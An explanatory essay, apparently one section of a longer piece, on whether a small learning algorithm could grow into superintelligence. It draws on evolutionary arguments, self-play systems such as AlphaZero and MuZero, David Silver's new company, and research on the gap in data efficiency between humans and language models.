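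Byrnes acknowledges that evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby would probably reject this view, because they believe the mind has many innate specialised parts. He says he is confident mainly because the assumption has helped him explain other facts about brains and behaviour over the years. That is a reasonable basis for pursuing a theory, but it is hard for others to check.

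A copy of the cortex might not be enough. Sutskever told Patel about a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. He remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever infers that evolution may have built in something like a value function, and that people may need it to be effective. He thinks emotions may be simple enough for researchers to map, so including such a value function would add to the seed without necessarily making it large.

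Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy created one, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language. Creoles arose in a similar way. Byrnes argues that a language model would never create a grammatical language if its training data contained none. This is good evidence that human learning involves more than imitation, and that some important content doesn't have to come from earlier generations. However, we would also expect it if children had innate machinery for grammar, which Zador suggests the brain's language areas may provide.

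### Compact but hard to find

A small genome may be the product of an enormous search. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, cite a very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. Levin's search method shows how a short program can be almost impossible to find even when it is easy to recognise. If evolution needed that many trials to find the brain's algorithm, the algorithm's small size is little evidence that people could easily invent it.

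Byrnes agrees that compact things can be hard to find, and uses this to explain why nobody has found a small starting system that could learn to become superintelligent. Many elegant mathematical proofs took a great deal of work to discover. The Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, remains unsolved despite a long-standing million-dollar prize. This comparison also weakens any prediction that such a system will be found soon.

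A better reply is that evolution wasn't directed at intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of natural selection acted on other things, such as cell chemistry and the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Engineers can avoid this waste, although repeating evolution by brute force would still need far more computing power than anyone has.

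Researchers can also study the finished brain, which evolution couldn't do. How much this helps depends on how easily they can work out how the brain functions. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do, and Byrnes calls the working simulations unimpressive toys. He wouldn't rule out success within five years, but says it might take a hundred.

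### Individual learning and accumulated culture

Modern humans appeared a few hundred thousand years ago and began farming only about 12,000 years ago. For most of that time, people with essentially the same kind of brain built no cities and did no science. The inventions in Byrnes's argument came from a great many people, each starting with what earlier generations had worked out. One person raised without that knowledge would not invent a rocket. This history supports Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content.

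Culture could also account for some of the gap in ability between people and chimpanzees. If a small change made people slightly better at copying and teaching, knowledge could start to accumulate across generations. Later generations would then be far more capable, even if each individual was only a slightly better learner. In that case, we could infer little from the small evolutionary distance about how powerful one brain is on its own.

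Byrnes can answer that culture also needs an explanation, since nobody gave people their first languages, tools or sciences. *Foom & Doom 1* applies his claim to groups as well as individuals. Groups of people build companies and go to the moon without help from a more intelligent species, so groups of machines with a similar algorithm could do the same. Machines could also pool what their copies learn, so a group of them might accumulate knowledge much faster than people did.

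The objection is weaker if the machine can read, because it can start with the culture that people have already produced. It matters more for Silver's learner, which uses no human data and would have to replace thousands of years of shared discoveries with its own experience. The objection is also a reason not to treat one brain's lifetime of learning as all the learning needed to invent science. That lifetime better measures the learning needed to absorb existing knowledge and add a little to it.

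### Our own existence as evidence

Shulman and Bostrom examine a flaw in the common argument that intelligence can't be very hard to produce, since blind evolution produced it. Everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that happens on most planets with life or takes so much luck that it happens on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Because of this observation selection effect, we could never have observed a failure on our own planet.

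Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. If the universe is big enough to contain observers whether intelligence evolves easily or rarely, a random observer will come from a planet where it evolved in either case, so our existence favours neither theory. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for theories that imply more observers. It therefore favours easy evolution by an enormous factor, even before we consider evidence such as fossils, and some people find this hard to accept.

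Other animals provide evidence with less of this bias, because people would be here to ask the question even if octopuses, crows and elephants had never become intelligent. In slides on the same subject, Shulman notes that these animals' intelligence seems to have evolved fairly easily from a common ancestor resembling a flatworm. Human-level intelligence may also be fairly easy to evolve, or the last step from animals like these may be very hard. Or that common ancestor may, by luck, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

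The physicist Brandon Carter introduced the idea of a hard step, one that is essential to an outcome but unlikely in the time available. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) explains that such a step should have happened only once. Human-level intelligence has evolved only once, as far as we know, but intelligence like that of crows and octopuses has evolved more than once. Zador sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks, which is a reason to think the last step to human-level intelligence was small, though even a small genetic change can be improbable.

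Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, without the self-indication assumption, the data are consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. But the data rule out many specific versions of that theory, so Shulman and Bostrom think the evolutionary argument should still make us more confident that human-level AI is feasible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports their conclusion that selection effects "do not cripple" the argument.

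The selection effect weakens the claim that the algorithm is easy to find, but not the claim that it exists, because human brains work no matter how unlikely they were to evolve. If their evolution was extremely unlikely, researchers who hope to discover a comparable algorithm independently have much less reason for optimism than those who try to copy it from the brain.

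## Learning from self-play and simulated experience

Researchers who hope to discover a small learner without copying the brain can point to three DeepMind programs, built between 2017 and 2019, that became superhuman at board games without studying human games. AlphaGo Zero learned Go. AlphaZero applied a more general version of the method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. MuZero then matched AlphaZero without using the rules to plan. All three started with random weights and produced their own training data through self-play. They are the best evidence that a program can learn without human examples, at least when people can give it a game to play.

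### How AlphaGo Zero improves on its own moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes in a board position and produces a probability p for each possible move, along with a number v that predicts the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The network's weights start out random, so its initial predictions are useless.

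Before each move, the program uses the network to look ahead, with a technique called Monte Carlo tree search. It runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position. At every step of a simulation, it picks the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average result predicted so far for lines that go through that move, and U is a bonus for moves that deserve more attention:

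$$U=c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N}$$

Here P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have already tried it, N_total is the number that have tried any move from that position, and c is a constant. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates Q for every move that led there. The search therefore tries a move with a high P early, but keeps returning to it only if the network rates the positions that follow highly.

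Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 30%, but the search keeps finding better positions after B. By the end, the search might have tried B 1,200 times and A 300 times (the numbers are invented). B's share of the 1,600 simulations is 75%, and this share, called π, becomes the network's training target. After training, the network should give B a probability closer to 75% without any search. Early in a game, the program picks its moves at random in proportion to these shares, which gives it a variety of positions to learn from.

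The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner. It then adjusts the weights θ to reduce this loss:

$$l=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

In the first term, z is the actual result, +1 or −1, for the player whose turn it was. If the network predicted 0.2 and that player lost, the error is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the search's. The third discourages large weights, which helps prevent the network from memorising its games. (The constant c is not the one in the search formula.) A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search provides better targets for training the network again.

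Self-play works from a random start because the program can always score a finished game correctly. It can first learn to judge positions near the end, then use those judgments to evaluate earlier ones.

Turing worried that rewards alone could convey very little to a pupil. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, which is one bit, so the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's first run provided at most about 600 kilobytes of reward. The program's search provided far more detailed feedback, a target probability for every move in a position. Training used 1.4 billion samples of these positions (700,000 batches of 2,048), and the program computed all the targets from the rules and its own games.

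### What human games would have added

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate expert human players. That network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

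Imitation alone is a weak comparison for self-play because it has no way to improve on its teachers. AlphaGo Master is a better one because it started with human games and then trained with the same self-play algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. A second version of AlphaGo Zero, with a larger network and 40 days of training, beat Master by 89 games to 11. Master also used handcrafted descriptions of the board, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games, but it provides no sign that they gave a lasting advantage.

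AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences that professionals use and later came to favor variations that nobody had known. It learned ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, surprisingly late. Human beginners learn them early, so its route to expertise evidently differed from a person's.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then introduced AlphaZero, which dropped some of AlphaGo Zero's Go-specific features. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected, which isn't true of chess. AlphaZero didn't use this fact, even for Go. It used the same settings for all three games, apart from adjusting the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves. It still trained a separate network for each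 game, so only the learning algorithm was general.

| Training run | Games of self-play | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours |

AlphaZero's short training times depended on a great deal of hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, to play the games, and 64 newer TPUs to train the network. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero's network on 64 graphics processors.

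In 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It won 90 of 100 games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and lost 8. In Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million or so, because its network had learned which moves were most promising.

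### What MuZero removed

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to determine which moves are legal, which position follows a move, and whether the game is over. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaces the rules in all three roles with a model that the program learns from experience.

One function in MuZero turns an observation, such as the board, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second function takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. A third uses the hidden state to predict move probabilities and the final result, as AlphaZero's network does. The program can therefore plan by simulating a sequence of moves, even though no one programmed in what each move does. Training adjusts all three functions together so that their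 predictions five steps ahead match what actually happened and what the search recommended.

The hidden states only have to predict rewards, results and good moves. They don't have to represent the board accurately, or at all. MuZero can effectively learn its own version of the rules, as long as that version leads to good plans.

Schrittwieser and colleagues kept the tree search in MuZero. The program still receives the list of legal moves in the actual current position, though not in the positions it simulates. The rules are no longer built into the seed, but the game environment still enforces them and determines the winner.

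MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games from screen images. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, its median score was 2,041%. It used 20 billion frames per game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play. A version designed to reuse its experience used 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play, and had a median score of 731%.

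Two exceptions were Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored 4,753 points and MuZero scored none, and Venture, where the human scored 1,188 and MuZero averaged 0.4. Random play scores zero in both games, so a learner that starts at random has almost no rewards to learn from. Two earlier programs scored 2,000 to 2,500 points in Montezuma's Revenge, so the obstacle can be at least partly overcome, but MuZero's success in other games depended on finding some reward by chance early on.

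The learned model also seemed more reliable in Go than in Atari games. In Go, MuZero planned as well as a program that was given the exact rules, even when it searched for about 100 times longer than it had in training. In Atari, longer searches brought little improvement beyond about 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attribute to a less accurate model. An agent in the real world would have to model an environment much messier than Go or an Atari game.

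### Was AlphaZero a blank slate?

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as starting "tabula rasa" (as a blank slate). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that this was wrong. The programmers had built in the tree search, the rules and the layout of the board. The networks also used convolution, a design that looks for the same local patterns everywhere on the board. AlphaGo Zero also had built into it the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. Its designers knew a lot about Go, and one of them, Fan Hui, had been European champion.

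Marcus compared these programs with an earlier DeepMind system for Atari games, which was given no rules, tree search or game-specific descriptions. He suspected, without direct evidence, that DeepMind had tried this system on Go, failed and not reported it. If the simpler system couldn't have learned Go, the added structure must explain part of the later programs' success, and AlphaGo Zero would support building in the right structure.

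Silver and colleagues had listed most of this built-in knowledge themselves, so part of the dispute is about what to call it. Their experiments show that some of it was unnecessary. AlphaZero didn't use the rotations and reflections, yet it became stronger than the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. When the researchers replaced the grid-shaped description of chess and shogi moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower and the final result almost the same.

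MuZero is the best reply to Marcus's criticisms, although its designers didn't present it as one. Marcus had complained that AlphaZero couldn't learn the rules of a game, and MuZero learned enough about them to plan. He had also predicted that a system for both board games and Atari would need more built-in machinery than one for either alone. MuZero handled both with one algorithm and less knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero, though with different settings, such as 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. But every revision kept tree search, which Marcus considered crucial.

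Marcus shows that AlphaZero began with built-in structure, including tree search and convolution, but this structure doesn't make the starting system large. A few pages of code can specify a tree search, and convolution is useful for far more than Go. The case for a small learner requires only that the starting system be compact, so it can include some built-in structure.

Marcus's argument about generality is more serious. If researchers keep removing built-in parts and the system still masters Go, they have learned only which parts are enough for problems like Go, in which two players take turns, nothing is hidden and chance plays no role. Language might need built-in operations on grammatical structures, and forming alliances might need a built-in ability to reason about other minds. A starting system that could learn everything might then need many built-in parts. Marcus proposed ten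 candidates, including representations of objects and of cause and effect. In a 2017 debate, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, answered that none of them had to be innate. Marcus acknowledged that the positive case was the weaker half of his argument, because nobody had searched systematically for built-in knowledge that would help across many kinds of problem.

### What a game provides for free

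The success of self-play also depends on the games themselves. They can be played quickly, and losing does no damage. AlphaZero played about 1,360 games of chess per second during training. The rules also determine a clear result, so nobody has to judge who played better.

Self-play also gives the learner an opponent that is always at the right level. A beginner who plays only against a champion loses every game and can't tell which of his moves were less bad. A program that plays against itself wins about half the time at every stage, so the result still depends on how well it plays. Because the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, nobody has to design a series of lessons.

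Most real activities lack at least one of these advantages. Nobody can found a company a thousand times a second, and a patient's recovery doesn't show clearly which treatment caused it. Anyone who wants to extend the method to such activities has to find substitutes for the missing advantages.

### A generator of worlds

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, replaces the single game with a generator of games. The team trained an agent called AdA in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. AdA sees the world in first-person images and receives a reward only when it satisfies a goal, such as arranging objects in a certain way.

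Each task can have its own rules for how objects interact. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, one rule might replace them with a purple cube and a black cube. The generator can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent has to experiment to find out which objects combine, without using up the ones it needs.

AdA attempts each task several times, for 10 to 40 seconds at a time. The world resets between attempts, but the agent keeps its memory, so during training it can get more reward by exploring early and then using what it discovers. The slow learning algorithm that people wrote gradually produces a faster one inside the network, which works through the agent's memory. AdA can therefore still work out an unfamiliar task after training ends and its weights no longer change.

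AdA also needed a substitute for the well-matched opponent, because most random tasks were too easy or too hard for it to learn anything from them. One method compared AdA's score on a new task with the score of a policy that did nothing, and used the task only if the results suggested that AdA could learn from it. Another kept an archive of the tasks on which AdA seemed to have the most room for improvement. Both methods strongly improved its performance and training efficiency.

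On new tasks that people had designed, AdA adapted within minutes, about as fast as human players who had practised in the same world. Its performance improved with larger networks, longer memory and more varied training tasks. A standard recurrent network, which compresses its past into a fixed-size summary, couldn't adapt to these tasks, but a transformer that looked back at earlier moments could.

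The comparison with people covers only the last stage of learning. A smaller agent, which had also learned from scratch, guided AdA for its first four billion training steps. If each step is one of the agent's observations, those steps alone represent about 17 years of simulated experience. The tests, all within XLand, show that an agent can learn how to learn without human examples, but only for new combinations of shapes, colours and rules that its designers had made possible.

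### Zero data, but a trained model

*Absolute Zero* (2025) uses computer programs instead of a simulated world. A language model invents three kinds of programming problems and then tries to solve them itself. In deduction, it must predict a program's output from the program and its input. In abduction, it must find an input that makes a given program produce a given output. In induction, it must write a program from examples of inputs and outputs and a short description.

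The model proposes a problem by looking at earlier examples and writing a new program. A computer runs the program and rejects it if it doesn't work, might be unsafe or gives different results each time. Otherwise, the program's output becomes the correct answer. Each trial therefore takes few resources and has a clear result. Because the same model sets and solves the problems, they can become harder as it improves.

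The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers to this stage of training. The algorithm requires a pretrained language model, which also writes the examples that start the process. The model has already learned from a large amount of human text and code before it invents its first problem.

A random network would probably learn almost nothing from this method. AlphaZero's first moves are random but always legal, so every game ends in a result that the program can learn from. Random characters almost never form a working program, so nearly everything a random network wrote would fail to run. People could restrict its output to valid code, much as DeepMind restricted AlphaZero to legal moves, but most random valid programs do nothing interesting. *Absolute Zero* therefore describes a way for a model that already has a lot of knowledge to acquire more, and it isn't evidence that a small seed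 could learn to program from nothing.

### The era of experience

In an April 2025 paper, Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed applying the same idea far beyond games. They predict an "Era of Experience", in which AI systems acquire superhuman abilities mainly by acting and observing the consequences. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, they expect experience to become the main source of improvement and eventually to far exceed the amount of human data that today's systems use.

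Silver and Sutton want agents that keep learning for months or years instead of training once. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, these agents would use world models, internal simulations that predict the consequences of their actions. An agent learns its world model, as MuZero learns its hidden states, whereas people build simulators such as XLand and put agents inside them. An agent with a good world model could rehearse an action many times before trying it in reality, but it would first need enough real experience to make the model accurate.

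A system that learns mainly from experience can still start with a language model. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is a purer test of whether superintelligence could be learned from a small starting system. The company says it aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge." Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver* reports that Silver, in an interview with WIRED, compared human data to a fossil fuel that had provided an amazing shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source. He wants a system that discovers new forms of science, technology, government or economics on its own.

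The company, which Silver registered in London in November 2025, has raised 1.1 billion dollars at a valuation of 5.1 billion. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)* lists Nvidia, Google and the British state's AI fund among the investors. It also quotes Silver as hoping for a breakthrough on the scale of Darwin's, a law that would explain and build all intelligence. Silver is betting that a compact general algorithm exists, which is the first premise of the small-learner argument.

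In June 2026, Stanciuc reported that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, would use Google's data centres and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (*AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, 2026). In September, Kahn reported that Silver had recruited senior staff from Google DeepMind, the AI company InstaDeep and the venture firm Flying Fish (*Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, 2026). They have the title of cofounder, though Constantin points out that none of them founded the company (*The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, 2026). One is Junhyuk Oh, who helped to develop value prediction networks, which Schrittwieser and colleagues call perhaps the closest precursor to MuZero. Another is Lasse Espeholt, the lead author of an earlier system for learning Atari games. The team therefore has direct experience of the methods it wants to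 extend. But Folha de Pernambuco describes the company as working in secret, and while its money, staff and chips are evidence of confidence in Silver, they are not evidence that the method works outside games.

### Which world would teach language or physics?

To learn anything beyond games, a system without human data needs an environment that contains what it should learn and a reward that leads it to learn that. Both are easy to imagine for some practical work. Folha de Pernambuco lists robotics and power grids among the intended applications, and a grid operator can measure how much electricity it wastes, so a system could be rewarded for reducing that waste. It is much harder to say what environment and reward would lead a randomly initialized network to learn language or physics.

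Agents that earn rewards by cooperating might develop their own signals, much as the children who created Nicaraguan Sign Language did. But those children had human brains and human lives to talk about. Agents in XLand might develop a code for spheres and cubes that no person could understand. AdA didn't have to invent such a code, because its designers wrote its goals in an artificial language and gave it the encoded version.

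To learn English, an agent would need contact with English speakers. It could talk to them and receive a reward when they understood. But their replies would effectively be human data, and few people would keep talking to a system that began by producing random sounds. A pretrained model avoids the second problem because it can hold a conversation from the start.

A simulator can reveal the consequences of known physical laws, which is enough for many problems in engineering and chemistry, though exact simulation often takes too much computation. A simulator can't teach fundamental physics that its programmers don't know. Sutton doubts that simulators can be enough. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student and co-founder of their company Oak Lab, believe that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must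 keep correcting its approximations through its own experience.

Choosing a reward is difficult even when an agent learns in the real world. MuZero learns only what helps it predict rewards, results and good moves, so a similar agent that controlled a power grid would not be trained to study the stars. Designers could reward it for understanding the world in general, but such understanding is hard to measure. An agent rewarded for accurate predictions could do well by staring at a blank wall, and one rewarded for surprise could watch random static forever. Rewarding improvement in prediction would avoid both problems, because the agent would soon have nothing left to learn from the wall or the static. But the agent could still earn as much reward for learning endless trivial patterns in the shapes of clouds as for learning a law of nature.

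Real experiments are also slow. At one a day, a laboratory would need about 120,000 years to run as many experiments as AlphaZero played games of chess, and a thousand laboratories would need 120 years. Faster chips wouldn't make a crop grow or a patient recover sooner. Silver's best answer is probably to combine the ideas behind AdA and MuZero. The agent would learn in simulation how to investigate unfamiliar things, then use a few real experiments to correct its model of the world. AdA adapted within minutes to new rules in the kind of world it had trained in. Nobody has shown that such an agent could do the same in a real laboratory, where it would have to learn far more from each experiment than AlphaZero did from each game.

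## Learning from far less data than language models use

AlphaZero could play 44 million games of chess because each one took very little time and computing power. A learner that has to read, talk to people or run experiments gets much less practice, so it must learn more from each example. People do this far better than current AI systems. Part of the third premise of the case for a small learner is that a machine could do it too.

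### How large is the gap?

In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words by age 18, which Patel rounds to 200 million tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes). He estimates that the largest current models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the person's total, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. Patel summarizes the gap as nearly a million-fold, which corresponds to a model trained on about 200 trillion tokens.

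Children also see, touch and move things. If this sensory information counts, Patel thinks a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens before adulthood, which would reduce the ratio to roughly a thousand. But he doubts that the extra data explain much, because blind people and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. Gwern makes a similar but more cautious point in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, writing that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks, but that their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, often remains normal. Blind people are the more telling case, since most sensory data come through the eyes. But a blind child still hears, touches and moves, so this doesn't show that a child could do without the senses altogether.

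Children can also choose what to learn about, by exploring or asking questions. Gwern notes that in theory a learner that picks its own examples can need exponentially fewer of them, which could account for the entire gap. However, what children choose to look at doesn't seem especially informative.

Driving is a less reliable example than it seems. Patel says a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, and that Waymo and Tesla have used at least a thousand times as much data as the teenager, even if his first 16 years count as training. At an average of 25 miles an hour, Waymo's 200 million miles of real driving take 8 million hours, which is only about 90 times as long as a 16-year-old has been awake. Patel's ratio therefore depends on Waymo's simulated miles or Tesla's larger fleet.

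### Sutskever's argument from recent skills

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that the most fundamental problem with current models is that they generalize dramatically worse than people. He compared two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He expects the second student to have the better career. Models are a more extreme version of the first, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate variations. He thinks this could help explain why models do so well on difficult tests and still make elementary mistakes. For example, a model may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when the user complains.

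Evolution is an obvious explanation for human data efficiency, and Sutskever accepts it for sight, hearing and movement. He says that at five he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his life in his parents' house and had seen little variety. Our ancestors needed good eyesight and coordination for hundreds of millions of years, so people may inherit very strong assumptions that help with both.

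Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Sutskever infers that if people still learn them quickly and reliably, they "might have just better machine learning, period", and not only a better prior (better starting assumptions). He also mentions language but gives it less weight. Language is a weaker example because people have been speaking for long enough that evolution could have adapted them to it.

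This is a good argument against a built-in talent for calculus, but it doesn't rule out more general inherited abilities. Someone learning geometry can use an evolved sense of space, and someone learning to program can use an evolved capacity for language. People also designed mathematical notation and programming languages for other people to learn, so it isn't surprising that they suit human minds. Marblestone told Transformer that people may have built-in biases for social decisions and for recognising faces, which would be little help in predicting how a protein folds. A stronger test of Sutskever's claim would use subjects that evolution hasn't prepared the brain for and that people haven't adapted for human learners.

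Sutskever cautions that neurons may compute more than we think. If so, people might learn more from each example because they use more computation on it, and a machine might have to do the same. He still believes that human learning points to some principle that AI researchers could use. He says he has opinions about what it is but can't discuss them publicly, so nobody outside his company can judge them.

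### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge tests how much a language model can learn from roughly the amount of language a child hears. Entrants may use at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. At Patel's rate, a child would reach 100 million at eight or nine. The organisers supply a collection that includes speech addressed to children, film subtitles and children's stories. Their current rules allow about ten passes through the words, because a child doesn't hear the same sentence hundreds of times.

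Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report on 32 models. Some did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability. They fell short of both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding.

Progress from year to year was slow. In the 100-million-word track, the winner on language tasks scored 58.4, below the 63.0 scored by the organisers' best baseline, a version of the previous year's winning design. In the 10-million-word track, the winner beat the best baseline by 58.3 to 57.3. A new track let models learn from a teacher model. In the winning entry, a Llama model rated the student's stories for coherence, readability and creativity, and the student learned from those ratings. The student scored 54.4, so this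 kind of teaching was less effective than training on more text. Models that also learned from pictures did no better on language than the best text-only models, although Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the design of that track may have held them back.

Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, kept the two word limits for the 2026 round and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. One entry, which *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes, learns how to divide words into pieces while it trains, whereas most language models use a fixed set of pieces. Its stronger version averaged 53.7 across six tests, compared with 50.6 for a standard GPT-2 model and 42.9 for guessing. Four of the six tests show where its ability lies:

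| Test | Guessing | GPT-2 | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence (BLiMP) | 50.0 | 74.7 | 78.2 |
| Basic knowledge of the world (EWoK) | 50.0 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| Applying a category's properties to its members (COMPS) | 50.0 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| Keeping track of what is in each box (Entity Tracking) | 20.0 | 16.9 | 22.3 |

The model learned a lot of grammar but almost nothing about the world. Its scores on the world-knowledge and box tests may be unreliable, and *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats both tests as supplementary because they appear noisier. But an eight-year-old could easily say which box holds the ball. The child has handled boxes and balls, while the model has only read about them, so the result could reflect its narrow experience as well as a poor learning method.

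BabyLM therefore supports only a limited version of the data-efficiency premise. Wilcox (2025) similarly concluded from the first round that models can learn robust generalizations about language from a human-sized amount of text, but don't yet do so by mechanisms that people could plausibly use.

### Using more compute to save data

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to match Patel's estimate for a person. They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better.

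The usual methods soon failed. When Kim and colleagues repeated the text too many times or made the network too large, it began to memorise its training data and its predictions on new text got worse. The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights like the one in AlphaGo Zero's training. The best setting for the largest networks was about 30 times the standard one. With N as the number of parameters in billions, the loss then followed

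$$L=\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}+3.43$$

The formula gives a loss of about 3.60 for a network with 300 million parameters and 3.47 for one with 1.4 billion. Even an infinitely large network would only get down to 3.43.

Kim and colleagues did better by training several networks separately and averaging their predictions. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order in which they read the data, but each seems to learn different features of the text. With 300-million-parameter networks and settings chosen for averaging, the estimated limit fell to 3.27. The researchers estimate that averaging more and larger networks could match the standard method's best result with 5.17 times less data. A single 300-million-parameter network trained to imitate eight of these networks kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

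The largest saving in data came from continuing to train an existing model on mathematical text. A group of models with averaged outputs, trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens, outperformed a model trained in the usual way on 73 billion, which Kim and colleagues count as a 17.5-fold improvement. Because those models had already learned from other text, the fivefold saving is a better guide for a learner that starts from nothing. It would reduce a 50,000-fold gap to about 10,000-fold, but that estimate relies on extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large networks.

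Patel argues that making current models bigger can't close the gap either. The brain's 100 trillion synapses far outnumber the parameters of the largest models, which he puts at about 5 trillion, so one might hope that a brain-sized model would learn as efficiently as a person. His answer uses a formula from a 2022 DeepMind study known as Chinchilla, which predicts loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

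$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that remains however large the model and its data become. The two fractions are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data, and A and B are constants. The study estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. When a developer splits a compute budget optimally between model size and data, the first fraction is β/α, or 0.82, times the second. An infinitely large model would eliminate the first fraction, so the second could grow to 1.82 times its size without raising the total loss. The developer could then cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel gives the figure as about 10 and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

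The calculation is sound for models that follow the formula, but a different training method can change the curve. Kim and colleagues trained with strong weight decay and found an exponent of 1.02 for model size, three times Chinchilla's. A commenter on Patel's essay also objects that loss isn't the same as ability, so a small reduction in loss could take a model past a threshold beyond which it learns new tasks from far fewer examples. The formula can't rule this out, but the commenter gives no evidence that such a threshold exists.

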